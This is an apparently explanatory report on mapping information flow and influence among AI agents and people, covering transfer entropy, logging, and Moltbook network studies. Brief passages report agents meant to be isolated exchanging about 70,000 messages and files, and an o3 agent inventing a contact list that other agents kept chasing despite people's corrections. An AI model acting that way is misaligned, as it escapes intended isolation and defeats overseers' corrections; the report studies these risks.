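# Mapping information flow and influence among AI agents and people to understand collective risk

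## What influence networks are and how they bear on collective risk

An influence network is a map of who changes whose behaviour in a group. Social scientists have mapped influence among people for decades. This report considers groups that also include AI agents, which are systems, mostly built on large language models, that take actions and exchange messages over several steps. An agent may act on a colleague's email or another agent's summary, and a person may then act on what the agent produced. Errors, opinions and deliberate manipulation can all spread this way, and testing one agent alone will not show how far they get.

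For example, a person might have to decide whether to renew a supplier's contract, with help from four agents: a coordinator that assigns the work, a search agent that looks up information, an analyst that does the calculations and a writer that drafts the memo. Each of these five participants is a node on the map, and a link from one to another is an edge. Edges have a direction, because the search agent's notes may reach the writer while nothing comes back. They can also have a weight, a number that measures the link's strength. A path is a sequence of connected edges, so the search agent can reach the person through the coordinator even if it never communicates with the person directly.

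Each edge stands for a route, called its channel, which need not be a message. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both read and write. *TrinityGuard* (2026), a framework for safeguarding teams of agents, represents a team as a set of agents, a set of directed channels between pairs of them, and a set of outside tools. This notation has no separate category for people, so an analyst who uses it has to add them.

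### Contact, information flow and influence

Contact, information flow and influence are different relations, though people who study these networks often conflate them. There is *contact* from A to B when B could have read A's output, *information flow* when B's output carries something that came from A, and *influence* when B would have acted differently without A's output. If the search agent posts a note that the writer can open, there is contact. If the memo repeats a sentence from the note, information has flowed. But the writer may already have had the same fact from the person's own files, in which case the memo would have come out the same and the note had no influence. There can also be influence without information flow, as when the note warns that a source is unreliable and the writer drops a paragraph in response, but the memo includes nothing from the note.

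An *interaction network* is a map of contacts, which an analyst can often build from logs and permissions. An influence network is much harder to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened without those contacts.

Moltbook, a social platform whose members are all AI agents, shows how far apart the two maps can lie. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put its population at about 2.6 million. For each comment, they measured how close in meaning the commenter's own posts were to the post it had commented on, before the comment and after. On average the distance did not change, and the results looked much like those for random posts from the same day that the agent had left alone. They call this "interaction without influence". (Their graphs also carry a warning about direction. The arrow runs from the commenter to the author, while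 the text that prompted the comment went the other way.)

*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents on the same platform, did find influence. Agents posted more after one of their posts won many upvotes, and early hostile posts in a thread made later replies more hostile. The two studies are mostly compatible, because Li and colleagues measured the content of an agent's later posts, while the *MoltNet* effects concern how much an agent posts and the tone within a thread. An edge in an influence network therefore needs to specify which behaviour one agent influences in another. Agents that take up the same habit at the same time may also be responding to a shared cause rather than to each other. *Form Without Function* (2026) attributes shifts in Moltbook's posting volume and comment rates to changes in the platform's instructions to agents, and the agents' uniform vocabulary to their underlying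 models.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish whether knowing the source helps predict what the destination does next (information transfer) from whether changing the source would alter it (causal effect). A common measure of information transfer is transfer entropy, which is how much one participant's past improves prediction of another's next output, beyond what the other's own past provides. They computed it for a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell updates by a fixed rule from its own state and its two neighbours'. In the regular background pattern, transfer entropy was almost zero because each cell's own past already predicted its future. Yet changing a neighbour would have changed the cell, so the causal effect there was about as strong as in the busier regions. Similarly, two agents that have settled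 into always agreeing could show almost no transfer entropy even though changing one's output would change the other's.

The opposite mistake, inferring influence where there is none, is just as easy to make. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) describes a case in which transfer entropy suggests that X drives Y over long periods, when an unobserved Z drives both. In the older literature, Lizier and Prokopenko use "information flow" for the causal quantity, which is called influence above.

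### Collective risk

*Collective risk* is the risk of harm that arises from interaction even though each participant passes its own tests. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that such harm is possible. It defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a forbidden set, then constructs two agents, one that never requests any program and one that halts on every input when left alone. Each agent is safe in isolation, but the pair is unsafe. The proof shows that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system, though it does not estimate how often real teams fail this way.

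*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides a less contrived example, in which populations of 50 GPT agents chose between roads. Adding one sentence, which warned that others might follow a routing tip, made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people's. Avoiding a road that others may crowd onto is sensible for one driver, so testing one agent would probably not reveal the problem, which arises when many similar agents make that choice at once.

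Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, suggest testing whether a team's failure is collective by removing the link between members and seeing whether the failure changes. If it stays much the same, the team inherited it from one member. If it becomes rarer or milder, interaction had amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination had created it. This helps analysts avoid assuming that the team caused everything that went wrong in it. The test does not work for failures such as collusion, because removing the relation leaves nothing to observe.

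The risk of harm to society at large is usually called systemic risk. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a Fraunhofer study, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use the term for events that significantly impair a whole system of people and technology, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. They count people and organisations as agents and draw them in the same diagrams as software, with different lines for information, communication, and coordination through a change in the surroundings, such as a traffic light changing. They mainly look for feedback between the parts and the whole, which can become unstable when it is only reinforcing.

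The first risk on their list, that AI systems supplying one another with training data may all get worse, is of that kind. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models a version of this loop in which people spread an AI system's distortions among themselves, and the distortions then return as training data. The second risk is echo chambers, which both agents and people can form. Darius and colleagues derive their risks from earlier literature and from two scenarios, a smart power grid and a welfare system, so their list describes what could happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

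### Network effects

Much of the current research agenda goes back to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI. The report names three ways in which groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors behind them. One factor is network effects, which are consequences that depend on how the properties of nodes and edges combine with the pattern of connections. A small change in the properties or the pattern can produce a large change in the whole network. The report gives the example of a power grid, where the line most likely to bring down the network need not be the largest or the most heavily loaded.

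Hammond and colleagues expect networks to change as AI agents replace people in them. The networks can be much larger because software is easy to copy, and they may be denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with almost anyone. Agents also pass on information and act faster than people do. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may prefer to deal with other agents, which would rewire the network and marginalize people, and that many agents share the same weaknesses because they are built on a small number of underlying models.

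Their other concern is error propagation. In a small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could still answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so that figure can't be assumed to hold for current models, but each rewrite still starts from the last one, so a lost detail tends to stay lost. Adding links doesn't always make matters worse. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a synthesis of research on mixed groups, reports that networks of language-model agents tend to converge on the accurate answer because the models already lean towards it. This is somewhat reassuring for general knowledge, but less so for a question about one supplier's paperwork, which no model will have learned in training.

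In June 2026 the foundation and its partners put money behind the subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited proposals on the risks of large populations of agents with many different owners. The foundation's agenda, *The Science of Agent Networks*, has five requests:

- methods to work out how the properties of single agents, such as their susceptibility to manipulation, shape what the group does;
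- tests for weaknesses of the network, including hostile subgroups and cascading failures;
- models that predict how group behaviour varies with size, diversity and topology (the pattern of edges);
- workable definitions of a "collective agent", since some existing ones need infeasibly many observations;
- evaluations for dangerous capabilities or goals that a group has and its members lack.

Influence mapping is mainly relevant to the first three. The full agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also calls for ways to detect collusion and trace failures to particular agents or interactions, when the overseer sees only part of the traffic. It excludes toy systems with no credible route to realistic agents.

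Demand for such methods now extends beyond academia. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, book travel and make purchases. Inc. Russia reports that Muse passed 10 million users about 40 days later, that about a quarter of those who set one up now use it daily, and that Meta plans to let the agents of friends and relatives solve tasks together. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which connects to Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). Even a single Muse user belongs to a small network, because a separate Sentinel agent must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse*). Outsiders can also change such a network suddenly, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse from its site on 20 September (Hindustan Times, *The keys to your accounts*).

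Companies have moved more slowly. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding, where one agent commonly assigns subtasks to several others that work in parallel. They also noted that agents working for different people in the same firm may interact without anyone planning it, through shared documents, calendars and code.

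### A wrong claim in a team of five

In the supplier example, the search agent picks up from a web page the false claim that the supplier has lost its safety certificate. A number from 0 to 1 measures how strongly each participant's output asserts this claim. The search agent starts at 1 and the other four at 0. In each round, all participants update at once. Each keeps half the weight on its own last output and divides the other half equally among those it reads. These weights are arbitrary and keep the arithmetic short.

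Arrange the team first as a star, in which everyone exchanges messages with the coordinator and with nobody else. The coordinator is then a hub, a node with far more edges than most. The matrix of edges holds all the weights in one table, with a row for each reader and a column for each source:

| Reader | Person | Coordinator | Search | Analyst | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
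| Coordinator | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Search | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Writer | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A participant's new number is the sum, across its row, of each weight times the current number of the source heading that column. In round 1 the coordinator reads the claim and moves to 0.125. The search agent drops to 0.5 because it hears no support for the claim from the coordinator. The person, the analyst and the writer stay at 0 because they have read only the coordinator's earlier output. In round 2 these three read the coordinator's new output, and each moves to half of 0.125, about 0.06.

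If everyone reads everyone instead, each row has 1/2 for the participant itself and 1/8 for each of the others. The person is already at 0.125 after round 1 and reaches about 0.17 after round 2. Of that, 0.0625 comes from the person's own earlier view, another 0.0625 from the search agent's repetition, and the remaining 0.047 from the coordinator, the analyst and the writer together. These three colleagues seem to confirm what the person had already read, but all of it goes back to one web page.

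The result also depends on where the claim comes in. Suppose the coordinator picks it up instead:

| Topology | Claim enters at | Person after round 1 | Person after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Search agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Star | Coordinator | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone reads everyone | Any one agent | 0.125 | 0.17 |

The star protects the person from a mistake at the rim but leaves them badly exposed to one at the centre. A map of contacts would not show this difference, because in every row of the table the claim can have reached all five participants by round 2. The claim's influence is the difference between a run with the false claim and a run without it. Without the claim the person would have stayed at 0, so its influence on the person in the first row is 0.06.

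Averaging weakens the claim because the search agent also shifts toward the others. If it kept repeating the claim at full strength, all of them would eventually reach 1 in either topology. Real participants may also adopt a claim whole or ignore it, which would produce different numbers.

In a real team nobody supplies the matrix, so the analyst starts by *recording* who took part, what each participant could read, and when. The analyst uses this record to *estimate* the weights, then uses the weights to *measure* the network, for instance to find its hubs. These measures help *predict* how easily someone could steer the group or how far an error would spread. The analyst can then compare a running system with the prediction to *detect* coordination or a cascade, a spread in which each adoption makes the next more likely. After a failure, the analyst tries to *trace* it to the participant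 and the step where it began. Mistakes in one step can cause mistakes in later ones. If the record omits a web page that two agents both read, the analyst may wrongly conclude that one influenced the other and trace the failure to the wrong agent.

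## Choosing what to record: participants, links and channels

Before collecting data, the analyst has to decide what counts as a node, what counts as an edge and how finely to divide time. These choices can greatly change the resulting network. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) built two networks from the same twelve days of activity on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and one has almost 300 times as many edges as the other.

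### What counts as a node

The smallest possible node is one call to a model, meaning a single request and its output. Calls are useful nodes for investigating a single failure because each has a definite input and output. But one task can take hundreds of calls, and most edges would only show an agent continuing its own work.

For most purposes, the running copy is a better choice of node. A firm can start many copies of an agent from one specification. Reid and colleagues count each as a separate agent because it has its own context, the text the model works from. Two copies of a search agent may read different pages and reach different conclusions, and a map that merged them could not show one misleading the other. If a new copy starts from the memory file of an old one, the cautious approach is to keep both as nodes and draw an edge from the old to the new.

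Treating a whole model as one node makes sense for studying the weaknesses its agents share, but it doesn't show how those agents affect one another. Giving each agent its own node, labeled with its model, therefore usually works better.

Outsiders who study a platform mostly see accounts, and one person may run many of them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 agents each. If 88 accounts praise the same product, it matters whether they have 88 owners or one. The owner is therefore the natural node for questions about manipulation or responsibility, but public data rarely identify owners.

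The safest choice is to record the smallest unit the budget allows and label it with its agent, model, account and owner. An analyst can merge small nodes later but can't split large ones. People need entries too, because a person who approves a memo without comment has still passed it on.

### What counts as an edge

The loosest definition links any two participants in the same thread. These links are easy to compute from public data, but they have no direction and may join accounts that never read each other's posts. Their number also grows quickly, since a thread with *k* participants produces *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links, or 499,500 for 1,000 participants.

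A reply is better evidence of information flow because it has a direction and a time, and whoever replied had almost certainly received the original. But replies don't show which posts were read and left unanswered. An agent may read a hundred posts, answer one, and be influenced by the other 99 in its next task.

The link closest to real contact is inclusion in context, where an edge runs from A to B if A's text was in B's context when B produced its output. An agent's output depends on its model, its context and chance, so a complete record of the context covers every way another participant could have directly affected that output. Normally only the agent's operator has such a record. There is no comparable record for people, since a mail server may show that someone opened a message but not that they read it.

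A shared file needs two entries, one when A writes and one when B reads. A single edge from A to B would not show which version B read, and other agents may have edited the file in between. Many analysts will find it simpler to make the file its own node, with edges in from its writers and out to its readers.

### Keeping causes before effects

When participants exchange messages over several rounds, the edges form loops, as when the coordinator affects the search agent, which then affects the coordinator. The analyst can remove the loops by unrolling the network in time, which means drawing a new copy of every participant for each round and letting edges run only from one round to the next. A participant that remembers its earlier output also gets an edge from each copy to the next.

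The five-member supplier team has 15 nodes, one for each member at the start and in each of the two rounds. In the star arrangement, the false claim about the safety certificate goes from the search agent at the start to the coordinator in round 1 and the person in round 2. No path carries the claim to the person in round 1, so the person's number was still 0 then.

Summing a month into one graph loses this order. Suppose the coordinator writes to the person on the 3rd and the search agent first writes to the coordinator on the 20th. The monthly graph contains a path from the search agent to the person, but nothing the search agent wrote could have reached the person along it. Such false paths are probably common on Moltbook. Price and colleagues found that 59% of accounts had less than an hour between their first and last recorded actions (46% acted only once), so many accounts in the same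 graph were never active at the same time.

Merging their daily graphs also raises the share of comment edges that are mutual. That share was about half a percent on a typical day but 0.95% for the whole period, partly because a comment on Monday and a return comment on Friday count as mutual once the days are merged. A single combined graph would also have hidden the rise in comments on a community about cryptocurrency payments, from none before 4 February to almost 8% of the total on 8 February.

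Combining some days can still be useful because a single day may contain too few messages between two participants to estimate a weight. An analyst who keeps the exact times can try several window lengths and check whether the result stays the same. For estimating influence, the window should be shorter than the time participants take to react, which for agents may be seconds.

### Channels and log entries

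Messages are the easiest channel to record, and many logs contain nothing else. Shared memory is easier to overlook. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A log of messages would not have included the file, but a record of who created it and what it was based on would have shown that it had no source.

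Tool results include web pages, database records and calculations. The log has to identify each page, or nobody will be able to tell when two agents have read the same one. If one agent can change what the tool returns, for example by editing a calendar that another reads, the tool is a channel between them.

Execution traces record an agent's steps, such as tool calls, intermediate results and errors. They are a channel when another agent reads them, as when a coding agent uses its predecessor's test log to resume a failed job. Analysts can also sometimes use them to reconstruct a topology that nobody documented.

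Whatever the channel, a usable entry needs five things:

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Search agent, second copy, owned by purchasing | Two copies look like one |
| Receiver | Analyst agent, first copy | Nobody can tell who actually read the note |
| Time | Written 09:02, read 09:05 | Cause and effect may change places |
| Content | "The supplier has lost its certificate" | Information flow is impossible to check |
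| Source of content | Supplier's web page, as saved at 09:00 | A shared source looks like influence |

The source is the field that systems most often have to add deliberately, because an agent that summarises a page does not automatically keep a link from the summary to the page. Where storing the full text is too risky, a fingerprint (a short code computed from the text) can show that two participants held identical passages, but the fingerprints will not match if one of them paraphrases.

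Even a complete list of permitted channels describes only the designed network, which may differ from the real one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### Standards for logs and identifiers

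The most detailed public format for agent logs comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the fields in a span, which is the record of one operation. These fields include the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, and the models requested and actually used. Only the type of operation and the model provider are required in every case. Developers must switch on recording of message text and the agent's instructions, so a log can follow the conventions without containing either.

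The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, notes that the format moved to its own repository in June and still had no official release on 21 August. Developers fill the gaps in their own ways. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* criticizes the website-building software's agent logs because they contain everything needed to reconstruct who called whom, but only as prefixes inside free-form tags. An analyst has to know those prefixes to recover the edges.

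Formal standards are at a similar stage. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* now lists the international standard as "under publication". According to VDE, the German engineering association, the European draft covers which events to log and how to monitor a system after sale, and distinguishes changes inside the system from changes in its users or environment. Another firm's agents would presumably count as part of the environment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed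 the high-risk rules, including Article 12, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent a persistent identifier tied to a named person who is accountable for that copy. OpenTelemetry asks for a unique agent identifier but leaves open whether two copies of an agent may share it. Shared logins cause a similar problem, because five agents acting through one service account appear in the log as one node. Vendors also implement identity differently, and Reid and colleagues report that no institution yet has clear responsibility for making the systems work together across firms.

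### Two networks from one forum

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts while people watch. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the forum, which by then claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Far fewer took part, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 distinct agents, 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments up to 29 March. Many researchers study Moltbook because they can download much of this activity through a public interface.

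Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 accounts. Their first network links two accounts if both posted in the same submolt (community). To stop large submolts from dominating, a submolt where *k* accounts have posted adds 1/(*k* − 1) to the weight of each edge between them. A submolt with five such accounts adds 0.25, while one with 5,000 adds about 0.0002. The second network has an edge from A to B if A commented on B's post, weighted by the number of comments.

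| | Joint participation | Directed comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,191 | 14,067 |
| Edges | 31,995,740 | 109,032 |
| Share of possible edges present | 62% | 0.06% |
| Chance that two accounts linked to a third are linked to each other | 99% | 2.6% |

Moltbook looks like a close community in the first column mostly because of how links are defined there. Everyone who posts in a submolt is linked to everyone else who does, and most accounts posted in only one, often the catch-all m/general. The network is more informative without its largest submolts. When Price and colleagues removed every submolt with more than 100 members, 804 accounts remained, in 99 tightly linked groups. Joint participation can also reveal accounts that act together, such as a cluster of 14 that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano.

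The comment network looks more like broadcasting. Only about 1% of edges are mutual, and none of the 20 accounts that rank highest for commenting on others is among the 20 that rank highest for attracting comments. The prominent accounts also differ between the two networks. An agent called eudaemon_0 ranks first in the comment network by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to comments from prominent accounts, but it is not among the ten best-connected accounts in the joint network. Anyone studying how posts spread would use the comment network, with its arrows reversed to run from author to commenter, the direction the text travels.

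### Who is behind an account

Neither network shows whether an account is an independent agent. Price and colleagues decline to make claims about this, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concludes that its data can't separate autonomous accounts from those that people direct or operate.

Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous accounts from those influenced by humans. Agents built on OpenClaw, the framework behind most of Moltbook, wake at set intervals, typically of four hours or more, so regular posting suggests that nobody is prompting them. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, and 55% scored above 1, which Li reads as human influence. As a check, Li used a 44-hour shutdown after which every agent needed new login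 details. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88% had irregular timing, well above the usual share.

This check is limited because an early return shows that an account had an attentive owner, but not that the owner chose its posts. An outage can also distort the score. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, but a single 44-hour gap after 30 four-hour gaps raises its score above 1.3, so the calculation must exclude the outage.

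Irregular timing may also come from software. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its data and found 99 of them irregular. Yet the typical gap between their actions was under four minutes, which the study considers a strong sign of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) found that eudaemon_0 posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, 48% of them within five seconds of the previous one. Some comments of over 500 characters came thousandths of a second apart, faster than a person could type them.

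But even when an account is automated, a person may have decided what it writes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the configuration files that give each agent its beliefs, personality and posting rules. An account can run unsupervised for weeks and still do exactly what its owner specified. Most Moltbook data can support claims only about what accounts did, and an analyst who wants to say more needs the owners' prompts and configuration files.

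### Who can see the network

A firm that runs all the agents in a system can in principle log everything they do. Reid and colleagues explain that once several organisations are involved, each keeps its own logs and usually can't inspect the others' agents. A marketplace or other host may see all the traffic on its own platform, but not the private files and instructions on either side. When agents meet on the open internet, perhaps nobody can see everything.

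Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations join their records in a shared log. Each would sign its own part with a cryptographic signature that the others can check. The signature commits the organisation to its account of an action, but does not prove that the action happened. Partners can sometimes avoid pooling raw data. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records.

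A forum's public data are partial in the same way. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that its agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents. If one of them reads a false claim on the forum and repeats it in its owner's email, the forum's data will not show it. Rate limits also restrict collection. For *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), Ting, Minetaki and colleagues planned to collect 10,000 posts but got 3,050.

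Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks. These platforms must also give eligible researchers access to public data. Moltbook was far too small to qualify, and agent accounts would not add to its user total because the Act counts only people and organisations. Article 40 does not cover a firm's internal agents. In the United States, access depends more on a platform's terms. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting public web pages probably does not break the main anti-hacking law, but it may still breach a contract.

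Privacy law limits what an analyst can keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a record relates to an identifiable person, and an agent's messages are often about its owner or its owner's contacts. TechRadar reports that an unsecured Moltbook database exposed over 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. The GDPR relaxes some rules for research if there are safeguards, such as keeping no more data than the study needs and replacing names with codes. It still applies to anyone who can reverse the codes. A sensible compromise is to store the message text separately from the senders, receivers and times, let fewer people access the text, and delete it sooner.

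### How missing edges mislead

Suppose the supplier team logs its messages but not its files, and a false claim spreads like this:

| Time | Event | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Search agent saves the claim in a shared file | No |
| 09:05 | Analyst agent reads the file | No |
| 09:10 | Analyst agent messages the coordinator | Yes |
| 09:12 | Writer reads the file | No |
| 09:15 | Coordinator messages the writer | Yes |
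| 09:20 | Writer sends the memo to the person | Yes |

The log contains a single chain, from the analyst agent through the coordinator and the writer to the person. An investigator would conclude that the analyst agent made up the claim and that the search agent had no part in it. The writer had already read the claim in the file, so the claim could still reach the person if the analyst agent were blocked, although the log would suggest otherwise.

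Losing edges at random also distorts the map. A log that catches 90% of edges contains every link of a five-step chain only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). It also understates the share of edges that are mutual, because the log has to catch both directions. If it catches a share *p* of all edges, the measured share of mutual edges is about *p* times the true one.

This gives a rough check on the 1% figure for Moltbook. Price and colleagues could download no more than 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so they treat their figure as a minimum. The true share could be 10% only if they missed about nine edges in ten. That seems unlikely for comments on posts, although the missing comments were not random and came from the most popular posts. The missing replies are a bigger concern because back-and-forth exchanges would mostly take place there.

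A few missing names can matter just as much. Sixteen posts in the data, fewer than one in a thousand, had no usable author, but they had received about 2 million upvotes, compared with roughly 4.4 million for all the named authors together. Price and colleagues left these posts out of their rankings because treating "unknown" as one account would have created a false hub, so the rankings may be missing some of the forum's most popular authors.

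## Estimating who influences whom

Once analysts have a log, they can estimate how strongly each participant responds to the others. They can look for patterns in what the participants have already done, or they can change one participant's output, rerun the team and see what else changes. Reruns give much better evidence, but they need access that outsiders rarely have, so many studies start from records.

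### Transfer entropy

The most common measure of influence in records is transfer entropy, which is how much knowing X's past improves a prediction of Y's next output that already uses Y's past. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) introduced it to discount similarities due to shared history and to allow different values for X's influence on Y and Y's influence on X.

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and a toss whose result is already known carries none. In general, the uncertainty *H* of an outcome is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible results and their probabilities. Write *x* and *y* for the latest outputs of X and Y, and *y′* for Y's next one. Looking back one step, transfer entropy is

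T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) · log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of the three values. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives an equivalent form that is easier to use by hand:

T(X→Y) = H(y′ | y) − H(y′ | y, x)

The first term is how uncertain someone is about Y's next output if they know only Y's last output. The second is how uncertain they still are if they also know X's last output.

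Suppose X is a fair coin tossed at every step, and Y copies X's last value 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise. Y's own last value doesn't help predict its next one, so the first term is 1 bit. Knowing X's last value makes it possible to predict Y correctly 90% of the time, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore about 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from Y to X is zero, because X's next toss is fair whatever Y did. Transfer entropy is not proportional to how often Y copies X. If Y copied 75% of the time, it would be only about 0.19 bits.

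These figures assume a very long record. In a short one, chance patterns look predictive and push the estimate up. With 20 steps, the estimate from Y to X would average roughly 0.07 bits, although the true value is zero. Looking further back makes this worse, because the number of combinations of values to count grows from 8 with one past step for each participant to 2,048 with five.

### Making text measurable

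Agents exchange paragraphs, which the formula can't take as input. The simplest solution is to score each message and apply the formula to the scores. For instance, a message could score 1 if it asserts that the supplier has lost its safety certificate and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring works well when the analyst knows what to look for, but it ignores everything else in the message.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, estimate influence without scoring, using the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. To measure influence from A to B, they compute the probability of B's next message twice, once with A's recent messages visible to the model and once with them hidden. The *semantic transfer entropy* is the difference between the two log-probabilities, divided by the number of tokens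 in B's message. If A's messages make each token of B's message twice as probable, the semantic transfer entropy is 1 bit per token.

The method hides A's messages by blocking the model's attention from B's new message to A's old ones, leaving all the other text in place. Deleting the messages would also change how the model processes everything after them. The method measures only direct influence, so if A convinces C and C then convinces B, the effect on B does not count as A's influence.

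Goodall and colleagues tried the measure on three sets of conversations:

| Conversations | Direction | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 300 chats in which one person asks another to give to charity | Persuader to listener | 1.70 |
| | Listener to persuader | 0.05 |
| 133 counselling sessions | Therapist to client, 23 low-quality sessions | 1.62 |
| | Therapist to client, 110 high-quality sessions | 0.76 |
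| 3,000 dialogues written by GPT-5-nano | From open-minded speakers | 0.52 |
| | From rigid speakers | 0.46 |

The counselling result makes sense because therapists in this type of therapy are meant to follow the client's lead. The charity result is more striking, with the same direction dominating in 98% of the chats. But the measure reflects how predictable the listener's next message is, not whether the listener was persuaded. A reply such as "No, I've never heard of them" is easy to predict from the question, but the person who wrote it may donate nothing. Personal stories were associated with lower scores, but Goodall and colleagues warn against concluding that stories persuade less.

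The main results had the same direction with three small open models, but their sizes differed. Estimated influence from open-minded to rigid speakers was 0.51, 0.39 or 0.44 bits, depending on the model. An analyst should therefore use the same model for all the scores being compared.

### Hidden sources, shared models and likeness

One of Schreiber's own examples was the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient. Transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than the other way round, but he added that both could be responding to some outside trigger. Such a trigger can produce a very convincing false edge. Suppose a hidden source Z, such as a news feed, produces a random 0 or 1 at every step. X repeats it one step later and Y two steps later:

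| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z (hidden) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Y always repeats what X showed one step earlier, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, the maximum possible, and from Y to X it is zero. Blocking X would not change Y, even though these values look like perfect one-way influence. If the log includes the feed, Z, the analyst can follow Schreiber's advice and condition on it by adding Z's past to the predictor's inputs. The false edge then disappears, but only if that past includes Z's value from two steps before Y's output, since the value from one step before does not help.

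Copies of one model share another kind of hidden source, their training, so two agents that never communicate can make the same mistake. Choosing models from different companies only partly prevents this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

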